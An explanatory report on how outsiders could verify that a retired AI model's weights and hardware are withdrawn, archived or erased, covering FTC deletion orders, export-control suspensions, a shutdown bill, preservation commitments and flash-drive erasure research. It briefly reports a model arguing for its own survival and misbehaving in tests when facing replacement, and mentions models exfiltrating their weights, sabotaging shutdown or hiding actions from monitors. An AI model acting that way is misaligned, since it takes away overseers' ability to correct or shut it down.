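# Verifying that retired AI models and their hardware stay retired

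## What it means to retire an AI model

Retiring an AI model means taking it out of use. The company that runs the model may stop answering requests for it, put it in storage, or try to destroy every copy. Most retirements are routine and done for financial reasons. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. But a model may also be retired because it proves dangerous, because a court objects to the data behind it, or because two governments agree that neither will use a certain kind of system. In those cases, people outside the company have a reason to ask whether the model is gone, which is hard to check because a model is a computer file that can be copied.

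### Weights, checkpoints and what it takes to run a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units with connections between them. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). RAND, an American research institute, uses "weights" a little more broadly to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. This broader meaning is the useful one for discussing what somebody could steal or keep.

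Developing a leading AI model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, takes far fewer resources. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, unless the developer has built the system to keep learning. A copy of the weights made at any point during deployment is therefore as good as the original.

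A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights. Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that they can resume an interrupted run, often with extra data that only the training process needs. When training ends, nearly finished versions of the model therefore remain in storage. Engineers also make compressed versions that store each number less precisely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a compressed version as a separate checkpoint, so an operator's promise to erase "the checkpoint" may not cover the version that customers were using.

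File sizes are easy to estimate. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. Among the models in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), one with 4 billion parameters takes up 7.4 gibibytes, or just under 8 gigabytes, which is what two bytes apiece would predict; a lower-precision version of it takes 4.9 gibibytes. The calculations in later sections use an invented model with 500 billion parameters:

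500 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 1,000 billion bytes = 1 terabyte.

The number is round but realistic. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as a terabyte-sized file, when the company had only about 300 employees.

The example model takes up one terabyte, which is easy to store and copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $90 for a two-terabyte solid-state drive, so the model would fill half of a device that fits in a coat pocket. Copying it over a ten-gigabit-per-second network link takes just over thirteen minutes. The copy is exact, and making it leaves no mark on the original.

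To run the model, the holder of the file also needs inference software and one or more computers with accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The weights must fit in the accelerators' memory, with some room left for the text being processed. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the example model needs at least thirteen of them, which in practice means two standard servers of eight. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. This is thousands of times less equipment than the training run required, and anyone can rent it.

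### Withdrawal, archiving and deletion

Companies use the word "retired" for several different things, and the differences decide what there is to verify.

When a developer withdraws a model, it claims that nobody is served by it, though the weights still exist. From the shutdown date, "every request fails" for software that depends on the model, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, for withdrawal on 23 October 2026. A claim of withdrawal needs to specify whose service it covers. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud, which also sold access to them, kept later shutdown dates, as *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) records. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced both that the company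 had retired the model on 5 January 2026 and that every paying user of its chat service could keep talking to it. Anthropic was open about this, but a reader who saw only the word "retired" would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The developer's own staff can also keep using a model internally after it is withdrawn from the public.

Archiving a model goes further. The operator keeps the weights in storage, restricts who can access them, and claims that "nobody runs it". Archiving is meant to be reversible. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and one reason it gives is that it could then offer the models again.

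Deletion means making every known copy of the weights unrecoverable, and people want it to ensure that nobody can run the model. The case for deletion is strongest when the model is dangerous. *On model weight preservation*, an essay responding to Anthropic's promise, imagines a model that turns out to be highly capable at building biological weapons. It argues that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them or the model might smuggle them out itself. Deletion also has to cover backups. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that handle personal data, warns that backups may still hold the data after a file is deleted or a rented cloud machine is shut off. If the developer ever published the weights for download, deletion in this sense is impossible.

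If nobody can run a model, then nobody is running it, and if nobody is running it, then it isn't serving customers. But a developer can stop serving a model to customers and still run it internally, or stop running it and still be able to restart it. Error messages shown to customers are therefore good evidence that the developer has withdrawn the model, but almost no evidence that it has deleted the model.

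### What happens to the machines

Hardware has its own kinds of retirement, and they line up poorly with those of the model.

| What the owner does with the hardware | The claim | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Switches it off | "It is doing no computing" | Someone turns it back on, within minutes |
| Reassigns it | "It now does only the work we declare" | The old model runs alongside or in place of that work |
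| Sells it | "We no longer control it" | The buyer runs anything at all, and may find data left on the drives |
| Destroys it | "It will never compute again" | The weights run on other machines |

Destroying hardware is the only permanent way to retire it, but that doesn't show that the model's weights are gone unless the machine held the last copy. An operator can also erase every copy of the weights and keep the chips to run another model. Verification should therefore focus mostly on the weights if the concern is a particular model, and mostly on the chips if the concern is a rival's total computing power.

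The terms can be confusing. *Green AI* (2025), a review of the environmental side of AI, uses "AI model disposal" to mean scrapping obsolete hardware. The company that holds a model also often does not own the hardware, because developers rent accelerators from cloud providers. As *CloakLM* (2026) describes this arrangement, developers keep control of the software but not physical control of the equipment. A full account of a retirement may therefore need statements from both companies, since neither can vouch for the other's part.

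### Who is checking whom

The operator holds the model or hardware and states that it is retired, and the verifier checks that statement. Baker and colleagues call these parties the "Prover" and "Verifier", terms from computer security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. How much confidence a tool provides depends heavily on who the two parties are.

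The operator's own auditor has the technically easiest job, because they can log in to the storage systems, read the records of who copied what, and question the engineers. The most likely problem is a copy that everyone has forgotten. The difficulty is that outsiders must then decide whether to trust an auditor the operator pays.

A customer can verify much less. For example, a hospital might have paid for a version of a model that was further trained on its patients' records, and now want that version gone. From outside, the hospital can see that its requests fail, but very little else. For anything more, it relies on its contract and on documents from the operator or a third party.

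A regulator can demand records, enter buildings and impose fines, so it has to allow for an operator who may be hiding something on purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. They are less hopeful about small operations, and a handful of loyal staff could run one retired model on two servers.

With a rival state, the operator may be a government, or a company under its protection, with the money to tamper with instruments and the power to keep witnesses quiet. Scher and Thiergart design for this opponent, and they judge that most of the methods they survey still need years of research. Inspection also puts the operator at risk, because an inspector who can read the weights to identify them can also steal them. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tests that release as little information as possible, ideally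 a bare yes or no, which is one bit compared with the example model's eight trillion. More encouragingly, Scher and Thiergart add that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, provided the governments involved allow it.

### Correct and complete

Suppose an operator declares three copies of the example model: one on the servers that answered customers, one in a backup system and one on a research machine. The verifier watches technicians erase all three, then reads the drives back. However, an engineer had put a fourth copy on a portable drive the previous spring. The declaration was correct, in that everything in it was true, but it was not complete. Even the most careful inspection of the three listed sites would not have revealed the fourth copy.

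The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and for its first decades it concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1993 it began a programme to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of declarations, according to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). Its board confirmed in 1995 that inspections should do both, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy. The glossary says the agency can provide only "credible" assurance of completeness, not absolute assurance. According to another IAEA text, inspectors cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates closely.

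Retired models are harder to account for than uranium in one respect, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. If someone removes a kilogram of uranium from a store, an inspector can detect the loss by weighing what remains. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) states that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary digital information is undetectable. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same impossibility and notes that encrypting the data does not remove it, since the key may leak or someone may break the cipher years later.

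Both papers look to quantum physics for a solution, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Weights that run on today's chips are ordinary data, so an operator who has already been using the model cannot use this approach to prove deletion. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) does mention protocols that can show erasure on ordinary machines when a device's memory has a known limit, roughly because filling the memory with new data leaves no room for the old. These protocols can establish what is on one device, but not whether the operator has a copy on another.

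So a verifier can confirm directly that a listed copy is gone, but can only infer that no unlisted copy exists. Two kinds of evidence support that inference. One is evidence of erasure, such as records, drives read back after wiping, destroyed encryption keys, and protocols like those just mentioned. This evidence can be very strong, but only for the particular devices it covers.

The second kind of evidence is evidence that the model is not running. A stored file takes up almost no space and gives off no signal, but inference needs accelerators, which draw power, exchange data and produce answers that somebody receives. For a related reason, Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on accounting for chips, which have a large physical footprint, while data has a small one. Unlike evidence of erasure, this evidence can reveal a copy that nobody declared. However, it covers only the places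 and period under observation, and it cannot reveal a copy that is stored but never run. Baker and colleagues also caution that small deployments could hide within the margin of error of power sensors and similar instruments, and sixteen chips in a data centre of many thousands is a small deployment. The operator of an archived model has erased nothing, so verification has to rely mostly on this second kind of evidence, along with whatever controls guard the archive.

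## What regulators, standards and companies ask for

How much an operator has to prove depends on what is demanded of it. Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has told several companies to destroy models they built from people's data. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off two models, which were available again nineteen days later. Anthropic has also promised not to destroy its released models. These demands call for different evidence, but in most cases the people making them have accepted a statement from the operator.

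### Orders to delete

The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so its case for making a company give up an AI model rests on how the company got the data. The argument is that a company should not keep what it built from data it got by deceiving people. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over its profits.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was an early target. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that the company had used deception to harvest personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users and profile them as voters. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, and the FTC issued its *Final Order* on 25 November 2019. The next important case was against Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo storage app called Ever and also developed face recognition.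 Everalbum accepted the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final order is dated 7 May 2021. The two orders are structured similarly, but their terms differ in ways that matter for verification.

| | Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Everalbum, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What must go, besides the data | Any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came wholly or partly from the data | "Affected Work Product": any models or algorithms the company developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information |
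| Deadline | 10 days after the order takes effect | 90 days after the order's issue |
| Who certifies the deletion | The company, under penalty of perjury | The company, under penalty of perjury |
| People who received the data | The company must give the FTC each one's name, address and phone number | No such clause |
| Material under a legal duty of preservation | May stay while the duty lasts | May stay, but the company must describe it and cite the specific duty |
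| What the FTC may examine | Documents, computers and stored files about the company's role and assets, with the passwords | Further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice; interviews with staff who agree |

"Affected Work Product" covers a model even if users' photos made up a tiny part of its training data. It presumably also covers a model made by training an affected one further, because the new weights would derive partly from the same photos. It is less clear whether the term covers a new model trained only to imitate the affected model's answers, because it wasn't trained on the photos directly. The wording of the Cambridge Analytica order, which covers anything that "originated" from the data, would probably include such a model more easily.

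The Everalbum order has a more basic gap. It does not define "delete or destroy", although it defines "Clearly and Conspicuously" in eight numbered paragraphs. It also sets no technical standard for erasing a drive, does not mention backups and does not require an independent expert to inspect the company's storage, so the company decides what counts as deletion, carries it out and swears that it has done so.

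A sworn statement still has some value because whoever signs it risks prosecution for a deliberate lie. The FTC also kept the right to pose as a customer without warning, which might reveal an old model still on sale, and the order runs for at least twenty years. But perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an executive who honestly believes that the engineers found every copy commits no crime by signing, even if a forgotten copy survives. The threat of prosecution therefore does much more to make a declaration correct than to make it complete.

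Little information about the result is public. Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021, and its chief executive signed the one-year compliance report on 5 May 2022. In that report, Paravision covers the deletion in one sentence, stating that it had submitted its written statements on time and that these confirmed the deletion. It does not say how many models it destroyed, what they were called, how staff erased them or whether customers had copies. Paravision also attached more than thirty signed forms in which individuals acknowledge receiving the order. These forms may be useful because everyone who signed one knows what the company had to destroy and could report a breach.

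Paravision also states that the technology it sells was not trained on data from the Ever app. Whether that is true may matter more to the people in the photos than the erasure of a file that has been replaced. An auditor with access to the training records could test the claim, but the order did not require such an audit.

Later orders did more to address copies held outside the company. In a 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops, the FTC proposed requiring the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Directing third parties to delete their copies doesn't ensure that they will, but the proposed order does at least cover those copies.

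In the most recent case, a company said it had deleted models although no order required it to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. The settlement that the FTC announced on 30 March 2026 bans OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It does not order any deletion, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to a document seen by Reuters (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). On 16 April the company told the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties.

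The evidence that Clarifai deleted the photos, a certificate addressed to a regulator, is stronger than the evidence that it deleted the models. That evidence is an assurance to a politician's office, which passed it on to the press. The phrase "any models" doesn't specify a number, and Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many there had been and how long they had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed copies or derivative models survive elsewhere. Clarifai had held the photos for almost twelve years by then, long enough for copies to be licensed and derivative models to be built.

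The FTC may now use this remedy less. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained available but that a remedy has to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford note that such deletions were common under the previous chair, Lina Khan, and that the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not include one either. If the trend holds, the FTC, which has the most experience of ordering companies to destroy models, will stop doing so before anyone has worked out how to verify that the models were destroyed.

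### Orders to withdraw

Governments worried about what a model can do have so far used a different measure, cutting off access. In the European Union, the AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The power covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and became enforceable in August 2026. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request safety measures when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide risk. The AI Office, the Commission's specialist department, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

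Although the Act calls this a "request", it lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one. In product law generally, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall covers goods that customers already have. The two may differ little for a model that runs only on the provider's servers, since the provider can end all use by shutting off access. They differ more when business customers hold the weights, and a provider that had published its weights could hardly recall them at all. All of these measures concern a model's availability on the market, so a provider could comply in full and still keep the weights in storage.

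On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was minor. It complied, but because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, it disabled both models for everyone.

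A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

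An export control limits who may receive something but does not take it from its owner. Anthropic therefore kept the weights and could resume service quickly once the government agreed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. During the suspension, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

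During those nineteen days, customers could see that their requests failed. The withdrawal also had to reach the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models, and Amazon's cloud unit said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC. Customers could not check compliance with the clause about foreign employees, because they cannot tell who is using a model inside the company that made it. Nobody has published any government request for proof.

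The partial return in late June also creates a problem for verifiers. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When the chosen organisations regained access to Mythos 5, that model was legally running again while Fable 5 was still off. An instrument that detected the model running could not have shown whether there was a violation. An order that names a product needs to specify whether it means the service, the safeguards or the weights.

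### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the US House of Representatives, would give such powers a more regular legal basis. The version dated 13 July 2026 covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

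The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". These incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

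The bill fairly clearly requires stored weights to be kept. Every action it lists concerns a running system or access to one, and a company under an emergency order must "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (automatic records of what the system did), probably because investigators would need both. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might try to order other actions, but an order to delete the weights would conflict with the duty to preserve them. The bill does not define "shut down", but the most natural reading is that the system is withdrawn and then archived.

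Of the legal texts discussed here, this bill has the strongest provision for checking compliance. The company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government must then verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

However, the duty to preserve rules out erasure, so inspectors would have to establish that an intact model is not running anywhere, and one clean inspection is weak evidence that the model will stay off. The bill does not specify how long the checks should continue. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, which might cover a shut-down model that somebody restarted by accident. As drafted, it does not apply to a developer that uses a model only internally, although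 the Secretary could revise the definitions each year.

### Official guidance on decommissioning

Most retirements involve neither an order nor an emergency, and several public bodies have published advice for them. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, the European training text on systems that handle personal data, gives the most practical detail, but it is teaching material and is not binding. The Australian Government's *Decommission* page introduces statements 40 to 42, which cover how government agencies plan, carry out and document a shutdown. It treats decommissioning as shutting down the whole production system, separate from retiring a single model or data set, and lists unauthorised access and data breaches as the risks to avoid.

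Two better-known documents cover retirement more briefly. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the European standards body ETSI used as the basis for a technical specification, has a principle on disposing of data and models. Under it, developers who decommission a model should involve the people responsible for the data and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US standards institute NIST advises organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, and to make named people responsible for deactivating a system that behaves in ways its owners did not intend.

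Put in order, the advice comes to roughly this:

1. Write a decommissioning plan, ideally when the system is first designed, and decide who is responsible for it.
2. Map everything attached to the model: the data that feeds it, the applications that use its answers, the machines, the configuration files and the stored copies.
3. Tell the owners, technical staff, data-protection officer and, where necessary, the users, and give them a date.
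4. Look for reasons to keep anything, such as retention laws, legal holds and unanswered requests from people whose data the system contains.
5. Record the system's final state, including software versions and unresolved problems, and write down why it is being retired.
6. Move users to the replacement, running both for a short time if the system is critical, and then shut the old one down.
7. Find every copy of the data and the model, including backups and test environments, and decide whether to archive or erase each one.
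8. Erase by overwriting the storage or destroying the encryption keys, following a recognised standard such as NIST's rules on media sanitization.
9. Log each erasure with its date and the person who authorised it, and collect certificates from any outside firm that did the work.

The European text recommends the map in step 2 to prevent everyday faults. For example, if a bank retires a fraud detector but leaves one connection switched on, customers may keep receiving false alarms about their cards. The map is also the closest thing in ordinary practice to the declaration a verifier needs. An operator that drew up its map years before the retirement, when it had no motive to leave anything out, has better evidence that it is complete than one that compiles a list after the order arrives.

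All of this advice assumes that the organisation wants to do the job properly. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends deletion logs so that the organisation can prove it followed its own policy. Because the organisation writes these logs itself, they would be very useful to an internal auditor, somewhat less useful to a suspicious regulator, and almost useless to a rival government.

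### When the law forbids deletion

Step 4 comes early in the list because deletion cannot be undone and legal duties to delete often conflict with duties to preserve. Financial firms may have to keep records for years. A hospital may need to retain an AI system's decisions in case a patient sues. A legal hold, an instruction to preserve anything that could serve as evidence in a lawsuit or investigation, can cover a model that a regulator wants destroyed.

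The FTC ran into this conflict at the start, with its order against Cambridge Analytica. The British data-protection regulator might be holding some of the company's information, so the FTC gave the company ten days to delete such material after getting it back. Until then, copies could lawfully remain with the regulator, and the company's sworn confirmation would come later.

The Everalbum order handles conflicting legal duties better. If another legal duty prevented a deletion, the company had to describe in its sworn statement what it was keeping and name the agency, law or court order responsible. Once that duty ended, the company had thirty days to send the FTC another sworn statement confirming that it had deleted the rest. The declaration, as nuclear inspectors would call it, can therefore be complete even when the deletion is not. A verifier knows which copy survives, who required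 the company to keep it and what event should trigger the next statement. Any retirement agreement could adopt this clause with almost no difficulty.

A sealed copy kept by a lawyer for litigation may exist for years, because litigation has no fixed end. That may be acceptable if the concern is privacy. But if the model could help someone build a weapon, most of the danger remains while the copy exists, and the people guarding it may be solicitors with no experience of protecting a file that foreign intelligence services want.

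Proving that a model was deleted creates a smaller version of the same conflict. The FTC required Everalbum to keep all records necessary to show that it had complied. To show later that a particular model is gone, a company needs a way to identify it, such as a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that reveals nothing useful about the weights. An investigator who finds a suspicious file can compute its hash and compare the two. This works only for exact copies, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.

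### Anthropic's promise to preserve

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its released models for the life of the company, along with every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to store the transcripts with the weights. Anthropic committed to recording any preferences the model expresses about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

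Anthropic describes several drawbacks of retiring models. Researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones, and some users lose a model they prefer even when a more capable one is available. The company's most speculative concern is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

A promise to store retired models may also improve safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when testers left it none, it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors", meaning conduct its developers did not want. A model that expects to be stored rather than destroyed may have less reason to resist, but only if it knows about the promise and believes it. Storage may also not satisfy a model that objects to its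 successor's values, the situation that provoked the strongest reactions in the tests.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. After retiring it in January 2026, Anthropic offered it to paying chat customers and, on request, to software developers, and said it would grant requests liberally. When the model expressed a wish in its interview to keep sharing its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter. Staff planned to review its weekly essays and post them unedited for at least three months. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. A verifier who finds Opus 3 running in 2026 has therefore only confirmed what Anthropic said it would do.

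When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some of whom had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Software developers had never lost access. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It was able to restore GPT-4o within days in 2025 because it still had the weights and machines already set up to run them. If it had deleted every copy of the weights, it could not have brought back the same model, since training again from scratch would produce different weights.

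### The dispute over keeping weights

The best general argument for preservation is that an operator can later delete a model it archived by mistake, but cannot recover one it deleted by mistake. Preservation also helps research. If investigators discover in 2028 that a family of models has a hidden flaw, they may want to know when it first appeared. Saved transcripts would show only how the older models answered past questions, whereas the weights would let investigators ask new ones. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to reflect a similar conclusion about models involved in accidents.

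Critics reply that an archive is one more thing to steal. But Anthropic has to guard its current models anyway, and a thief with a choice would take one of those because they are usually more capable. An archive can also be kept offline in a locked store, which a model in daily use cannot. This answer seems good enough for most retired models, but it gets weaker with time. Anthropic has promised to keep the archive for as long as the company exists, so the archive has to withstand every attempted theft until then, including attempts with tools that do not exist yet.

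Dangerous capabilities are a harder case for Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights. *On model weight preservation* raises the example of a model that can build biological weapons. The critics have the better argument here, because people sometimes discover what a model can do only after its release, and the published promise has no exception for such discoveries. A defender can reply that the promise covers models that Anthropic tested and then chose to release or use heavily itself, so the most dangerous ones should never enter the archive. Researchers might also need a dangerous model to build defences against it. Still, an exception for models that outside experts judge too dangerous to keep would interfere very little with the promise's other goals.

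The welfare argument for storing retired models raises different doubts. A stored file does not compute anything, so if a model has experiences at all, it presumably has none in the archive. It is therefore hard to see how storage benefits the model at the time. Storage could also expose it to harm if a thief or a careless future owner runs it in ways it would object to. Anthropic essentially replies that storage is cheap and keeps options open, since the company can still do something for a model it has kept if stronger evidence of moral status emerges. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a file that fits on a drive costing less than $100, but a much weaker one if the model is dangerous.

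Data-protection law may be another limit on Anthropic's promise to keep model weights for the lifetime of the company. A model can memorise personal details from its training data, and *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises treating an archived model file as carefully as raw personal data, and eventually deleting it, unless someone has checked thoroughly that no such details can be extracted. European law does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and keeping it for the lifetime of the company may be hard to justify. A regulator could also order Anthropic to delete an archived model on the same grounds as in the Everalbum case, and a public promise to keep the weights would be no defence.

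One advantage of preserving a model over deleting it is that the operator can prove it did so. It can run the model in front of a witness and compare the answers with ones recorded before retirement, or publish a hash of the model file on the retirement date and later let an auditor check the stored file against it. Anthropic's commitment does not provide for either check, or say what happens to the archive if the company fails or is bought. An operator ordered to delete a model cannot prove deletion in the same way. It can show a verifier empty drives, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the data was erased.

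## Erasing stored weights and controlling the keys

### Why deleting a file leaves it behind

To delete a file, an operating system normally removes the index entry that records the file's location and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the drive until the system writes something else in the same place. If an engineer deletes the example model's file from a server with plenty of free space, ordinary recovery software may be able to read most of the weights weeks later.

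Overwriting a file once on a hard disk is normally enough to destroy it, because new data sent to an address lands on the same patch of magnetic surface as the old data. On solid-state drives, which data centres favour for files that servers must load quickly, the old data can survive overwriting. These drives store data in flash memory, which consists of small pages grouped into larger blocks. A drive can erase only a whole block at a time, so it cannot replace the contents of a single page. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive writes the new version to fresh pages and updates an internal table that links the computer's addresses to physical pages. The old pages keep their data until the drive erases their blocks, and until then the computer has no address with which to read or overwrite them.

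Solid-state drives also contain spare flash that makes them faster and longer-lasting but that the computer cannot address. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues found that the drives they tested contained 6% to 25% more flash than advertised. They saved 1,000 small files on one drive, took it apart and found up to sixteen leftover copies of some files. Their equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

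### What researchers recovered from flash drives

Wei and colleagues tested erasure methods by filling drives with a recognisable pattern, running each method and then reading the flash chips directly. This bypassed the drives' firmware, the built-in software that normally controls what a computer can see.

Researchers collected twelve drives, eight of which accepted the standard erase command of the time. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether it had destroyed the key. Four others erased their data reliably. Two had a bug that made the command fail unless the drive had recently been reset, though they reported the failure. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

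Overwriting a whole drive twice usually worked, but one drive still held about 1% of its data after twenty passes. The team also put seven flash chips through a degausser, a machine that wipes hard disks with a strong magnetic field. Every chip kept its contents because flash does not store data magnetically.

Attempts to erase a single file without erasing the rest of the drive had the worst results. An operator would want to do this when a retired model shares a drive with models still in use.

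| What the team did to a 1-gigabyte file | Recovered from solid-state drives | Recovered from a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted it in the usual way | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Overwrote it with pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Followed a seven-pass US military procedure | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Followed a 35-pass procedure from 1996 | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |

Most of these figures are minimums, because the researchers tried several methods on each drive and a later one may have destroyed what an earlier one left. Nobody could run a model from a scattered 4% of its weights, but a skilled team with three quarters of them might be able to retrain the rest for much less than the original cost, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

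The researchers also designed firmware that would blank each leftover page by turning its remaining ones into zeros. This caused no errors in chips that store one bit per cell, but in several denser chips it corrupted neighbouring data, in one case after only two pages had been blanked. An operator who needs certainty should therefore move everything else off the drive and sanitize the whole device.

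Drives have improved since 2011, when none of the twelve drives supported a command to erase every block, including the hidden ones, because the specification was still a draft. According to a presentation at FMS (2024), a memory and storage industry conference, block erase now sanitizes a modern solid-state drive in a few seconds to a few minutes. But another presentation at FMS (2024) described faults found in reviews of unreleased and commercial products. In one review, reviewers found numerous sections of a drive maker's code that did not meet the current standard, all of which the company then fixed. In another, they found that a maker's firmware did not erase every copy of its encryption keys. The slides omit the companies' names and the number of products that passed, so they are evidence that such faults still occur but not of how common they are.

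### What NIST and IEEE ask for

The main American reference on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). NIST published the second revision, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), on 26 September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. They define sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". SNIA, a trade association for the storage industry, notes that adversaries will put more effort into recovering more valuable information. An operator erasing the weights of a leading model should therefore plan for an adversary with an excellent laboratory.

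In the draft that NIST released for comment in July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three methods:

| Method | What the operator does | Whom it should stop | Is the drive still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every address the computer can reach, or resets the device | Someone reading the drive through its normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | Typically uses the drive's own commands, which can reach hidden areas, to overwrite, erase blocks or destroy keys | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
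| Destroy | Melts, burns or otherwise ruins the device | A state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

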